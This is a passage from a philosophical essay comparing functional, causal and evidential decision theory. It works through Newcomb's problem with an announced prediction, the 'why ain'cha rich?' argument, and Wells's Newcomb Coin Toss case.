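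Greene also sets conditions for a fair test. The agents' credences must match the objective chances, they must have unlimited ability to calculate, and their rewards must not depend on which theory they follow except through what they do. The announced version can meet these conditions, because the prediction concerns only the act. However, the agent's theory must also be able to affect the prediction. Greene thinks that if the predictor made its forecast before the agent was born, the experiment would test whatever produced the agent. He examines the theories of Gauthier, McClennen and Meacham and finds none fully satisfactory, so his argument supports a kind of theory more than any existing example.

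Yudkowsky and Soares give three arguments for one-boxing when the money is visible. The first is that an agent with advance notice would commit to one-boxing, and that if a commitment is rational, it is also rational to behave predictably as if one had made it. The second is that rational agents shouldn't expect to lose by learning something, and FDT agents never do. The third is that FDT agents get more of what they want. They consider the third the most basic, and ask whether one would really hide decision theory textbooks from loved ones for fear that they would learn the correct theory and do worse.

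An EDT agent would reject the first argument's step from commitment to action, because one-boxing is no longer evidence about the money after a trustworthy announcement. An evidentialist can therefore consistently recommend making the commitment, but advise taking both boxes if the agent never made it.

### The case against

The obvious objection is that the agent knowingly takes less. When it hears "you will one-box", it knows there is $1 million in the opaque box and $1,000 beside it, and it leaves the $1,000. Greene reports that Arntzenius calls people who would one-box with the money in view "insane". Greene thinks this reaction is natural for anyone who considers only the effects of acts, but it is not an argument against judging theories by their effects.

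The objection is more serious when the predictor is fallible. If it errs 1% of the time, about one in a hundred agents that always one-box will hear "you will two-box". If they trust the messenger, they know that the opaque box is almost certainly empty, but they still take only that box and leave the $1,000. With transparent boxes, an FDT agent that sees an empty box can take the $1,000, so the announced version requires a greater sacrifice from an updateless agent. Wells says everyone agrees that a person who sees that the opaque box is empty should not take only that box.

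Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, makes a similar objection using blackmail. Suppose somebody can avoid ruin by paying $1 to a blackmailer who is very good at predicting who will pay. FDT recommends refusing, because people who would refuse seldom get blackmailed. Schwarz finds this insane, because the victim has already received the demand and can no longer choose not to be blackmailed. He admits that this isn't much of an objection, since neither side can prove its verdict from neutral premises.

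Schwarz also doubts that FDT agents do better. If we compare only people who are looking at a full box, those who take both boxes get $1,000 more. A commenter on his post replied that, if the predictor is perfect, a CDT agent can never be looking at a full box. Schwarz answered that he had fallible predictors in mind, but the announced version has a perfect one, so the commenter's reply applies to it. Nobody who hears "you will one-box" takes both boxes, so that group contains no richer two-boxers to compare with. This weakens Schwarz's comparison, but it doesn't show that leaving the $1,000 is rational.

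In another of Schwarz's cases, a man is deciding whether to have children. He knows that they would make him miserable, but he would rather be miserable than not exist, and he believes that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, he would probably not have been born. FDT therefore recommends having them, and he ends up with a much worse life than a CDT agent would.

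Schwarz's more technical objection is that FDT requires agents to suppose that a function returns a value it doesn't return, which is mathematically false. If anything follows from a false mathematical supposition, as mathematicians accept, then it is true both that the box would be empty if FDT recommended two-boxing and that it would contain a million. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that they have no satisfactory account of such reasoning, but think the problem is technical, since mathematicians reason comfortably about conjectures that may turn out to be false. Schwarz asks why the agent doesn't simply suppose that it is the kind of agent that one-boxes in this situation, which is possible. The evidential version of Meacham's theory does roughly this, so it avoids the objection.

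Schwarz would rather change agents' preferences than their decision theory. A CDT agent proud enough to prefer ruin to paying a blackmailer will seldom be blackmailed. The right preference could also help an agent that is told its choice in advance. If it would give up more than $1,000 to avoid taking the second box, it would one-box after either announcement and get the million. If it instead disliked proving predictors wrong, it would make whichever choice was announced and might get only $1,000. Schwarz favours a CDT agent that cares about other people. This agent would still two-box with transparent boxes, but he thinks such situations practically never arise.

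### "Why ain'cha rich?"

The remedies are attractive largely because they make agents richer, so it matters whether being richer is a sign of being rational. The best-known argument that it is, "why ain'cha rich?", began as an evidentialist objection to CDT. Wells describes two agents who face Newcomb's problem every month, with no memory of earlier rounds. Eva follows EDT and one-boxes, and Casey follows CDT and two-boxes. If the predictor is right 90% of the time, Eva averages $900,000 a month and Casey $101,000.

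One version of the argument has the premise that a rational choice maximises expected return. But the expected return here is just V(act), so this premise assumes that EDT is correct. Wells thinks the argument is better as an inference to the best explanation. People who follow EDT in Newcomb's problem are richer on average, and the best explanation is supposed to be that EDT gives rational advice and CDT doesn't.

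Causalists reply that one-boxers and two-boxers had different opportunities. The reply goes back to Gibbard and Harper, and Wells illustrates it with a case called Bluecomb. An observer looks at each agent's eyes and puts $1,000,000 in the opaque box if they are blue. Suppose that blue-eyed agents tend to one-box and others tend to two-box. The one-boxers are then much richer, but everyone would credit their eye colour rather than their decisions, since each of them gives up $1,000 a month by one-boxing. Likewise, if Newcomb's predictor relies on a brain scan, one-boxers are rich because they tend to have the neural property that the predictor looks for.

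The same reply can defend EDT in the announced version. Agents who always one-box hear "you will one-box" and find a full box, while EDT agents who trust the messenger hear "you will two-box" and find an empty one. On Wells's view, the predictor gave them different opportunities, so the $999,000 difference doesn't show that the EDT agents chose badly. He argues similarly about a version in which agents can look into the opaque box for free or pay not to look. EDT agents pay, and if the fee is small, they still end up richer than CDT agents, who look and then two-box. Agents who look and then one-box end up richer than both, but Wells attributes this to the predictor too.

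An evidentialist who accepts this defence loses a popular argument for one-boxing in the ordinary problem, but if she rejects it, FDT agents can use the argument from riches against her when the predictor announces its prediction. She could try to avoid this by comparing only agents with the same information, as Ahmed and Price do in the betting example. But if the predictor is perfect, nobody who hears "you will one-box" two-boxes, so she has to rely on her conditional probabilities instead of anybody's actual winnings.

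Yudkowsky and Soares reject the comparison with eye colour. They agree that rewarding agents for their decision procedure is unfair, but they see nothing unfair in rewarding them for their predicted acts, because agents have a say in what they do. On their view, Newcomb's predictor punishes agents for two-boxing, however they reached that decision. Schwarz replies that causalists will also call the problem unfair, since the payoff depends on box contents that the agent can't control. He thinks the notion of fairness on which FDT always does best is tailored to FDT.

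Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, makes part of this dispute more precise. He imagines a policy-maker who could get a whole population to follow some decision theory, and scores each theory by the average payoff that would result. If agents have correct beliefs, and their theory affects their payoffs only through their acts, CDT never scores lower than EDT. Newcomb's problem can break the second condition, because the theory may also affect the prediction. Let Δ be the amount by which the probability of a "two-box" prediction would rise if everyone followed CDT instead of EDT. Assuming that the predictor is accurate enough for EDT to one-box, CDT scores higher if:

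Δ < small prize / large prize

With the usual amounts, the cutoff for Δ is 0.001. If the predictor relies only on age, sex and education, changing theories doesn't affect its forecast, so Δ is zero and CDT wins, as in Bluecomb. If the predictor can detect the effects of the theory itself, for example in brain activity or eye movements, Δ can be as high as 1 and EDT wins by a wide margin. The accuracy of past predictions doesn't show which kind of predictor this is.

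Sjölander assumes that the agent doesn't know the prediction, so his result doesn't cover the version in which it is announced. But his way of scoring theories can be extended to that version. A perfect predictor must know how the agent would respond to each announcement, so if a change of theory altered those responses, its forecast would have to change too. EDT agents that trust the messenger would score $1,000, as would CDT agents, and agents that one-box whatever they are told would score $1,000,000. This difference gives a policy-maker good reason to teach people to one-box. Schwarz accepts that an engineer might reasonably design agents with such effects in mind, but he doesn't think this makes the agents' choices rational.

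### Wells's argument against evidential decision theory

David Lewis looked for a case in which causalists could put the question to evidentialists, and concluded that there was none. Wells offers one in which every agent has the same opportunities. A fair coin decides whether a box contains a $6,000 cheque or a $4,000 invoice, and the agent must take the box, either for free or by paying $3,000 for it. Paying gets the agent nothing extra. A predictor has forecast whether the agent will pay, and has set a light according to the following rule:

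| | Forecast "will take it for free" | Forecast "will pay for it" |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheque in the box** | Light on | Coin toss decides |
| **Invoice in the box** | Coin toss decides | Light off |

The agent may look at the light before it decides, or pay $2,000 not to look. Wells calls the case Newcomb Coin Toss. With a 99% predictor, EDT assigns these values, rounded to the nearest $100:

| | Before looking | Light on | Light off |
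|---|---|---|---|
| **Take the box for free** | $1,000 | $2,700 | −$3,900 |
| **Pay $3,000 for the box** | −$2,000 | $2,900 | −$3,700 |

Suppose the light is on. If the agent pays for the box, the predictor probably forecast this, in which case the light could be on only if the box contains the cheque. Paying is therefore almost conclusive evidence of a $6,000 cheque, whereas taking the box for free leaves about a one-in-three chance of an invoice. Similar reasoning favours paying when the light is off. An EDT agent that looks will therefore waste $3,000 whatever it sees. Foreseeing this, it pays the $2,000 to avoid looking and then takes the box for free, for an average loss of $1,000. A CDT agent looks, takes the box for free in either case, and makes an average profit of $1,000.

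Neither the agent's theory nor the prediction influences the coin, so a lack of opportunity can't explain the EDT agent's losses. Wells argues that the best explanation of the difference in outcomes is that EDT gives irrational advice, and he gives up the theory. He suggests that causalists can now answer the taunt "why ain'cha rich?" by asking evidentialists why they are poor.

Wells agrees with Ahmed and Price that Arntzenius's betting example doesn't support such an argument. He adds that it still wouldn't if agents could pay a small fee to silence the predictor. A CDT agent that understood its own reasoning couldn't be sure it would always bet on the Yankees, so it would pay the fee too and end up no richer than an EDT agent. In Newcomb Coin Toss, by contrast, CDT recommends taking the box for free whatever the agent expects to do, because paying costs $3,000 in every case.

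Wells's two agents have different credences about their own later choices, so one could object that they don't face the same problem. But the EDT agent seems to lose money because of what EDT would have it do after seeing the light, not because of this difference in credences. It loses less because it forecasts that choice accurately. If it wrongly believed that it would take the box for free after looking, it would look, pay the $3,000 anyway and lose $2,000 on average.

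An evidentialist could instead blame the agent's inability to bind itself. If the agent could commit to looking and then taking the box for free, it would do so and earn as much as a CDT agent. Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne defend a principle of this kind, which Wells takes from Meacham's discussion. It holds that a bad consequence doesn't count against a theory if only agents that can't bind themselves suffer it. Wells replies that the CDT agent can't bind itself either, so this inability can't explain why the CDT agent does better. He also thinks the principle is false. Agents that can bind themselves have more options and so face a different problem, and a theory's good advice in that problem doesn't excuse its bad advice in this one.

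Wells finds a weaker principle of Meacham's more plausible. It excuses a theory for a bad consequence only if no theory can avoid that consequence without binding. This doesn't excuse EDT in Newcomb Coin Toss, because CDT avoids the loss. In the announced version, it doesn't excuse paying $999,000 for silence, because a CDT agent would never do so. Without silence or binding, both EDT and CDT agents would leave with $1,000, and the principle doesn't excuse that either, because FDT agents get the million.

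Updateless choice gives evidentialists a better answer to Wells. Before the agent sees the light, the policy of taking the box for free whatever the light shows is worth $1,000, and the policy of paying for it is worth −$2,000. An agent that evaluated its policies this way, using only evidential probabilities, would look at the light for free and earn the same as the CDT agent. Wells's argument therefore applies to agents that reapply EDT after each piece of news, but not to agents that use it once to choose a policy. But an evidentialist who gives this answer also has to one-box when the million is in plain view, which many evidentialists regard as absurd.

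Wells's argument doesn't show that an EDT agent is wrong to avoid the announcement in Newcomb's problem. In his coin toss, the choice is no evidence about the contents of the box until the agent sees the light, and the agent gains nothing from the money it then spends. In the announced version, the choice is evidence from the start, and the prediction determines what is in the box. Wells himself attributes the resulting differences in wealth to unequal opportunities. His argument is still a problem for anyone who defends the EDT agent's refusal to listen, because the agent would also pay $2,000 to avoid seeing a light that couldn't harm it if it took the box for free.
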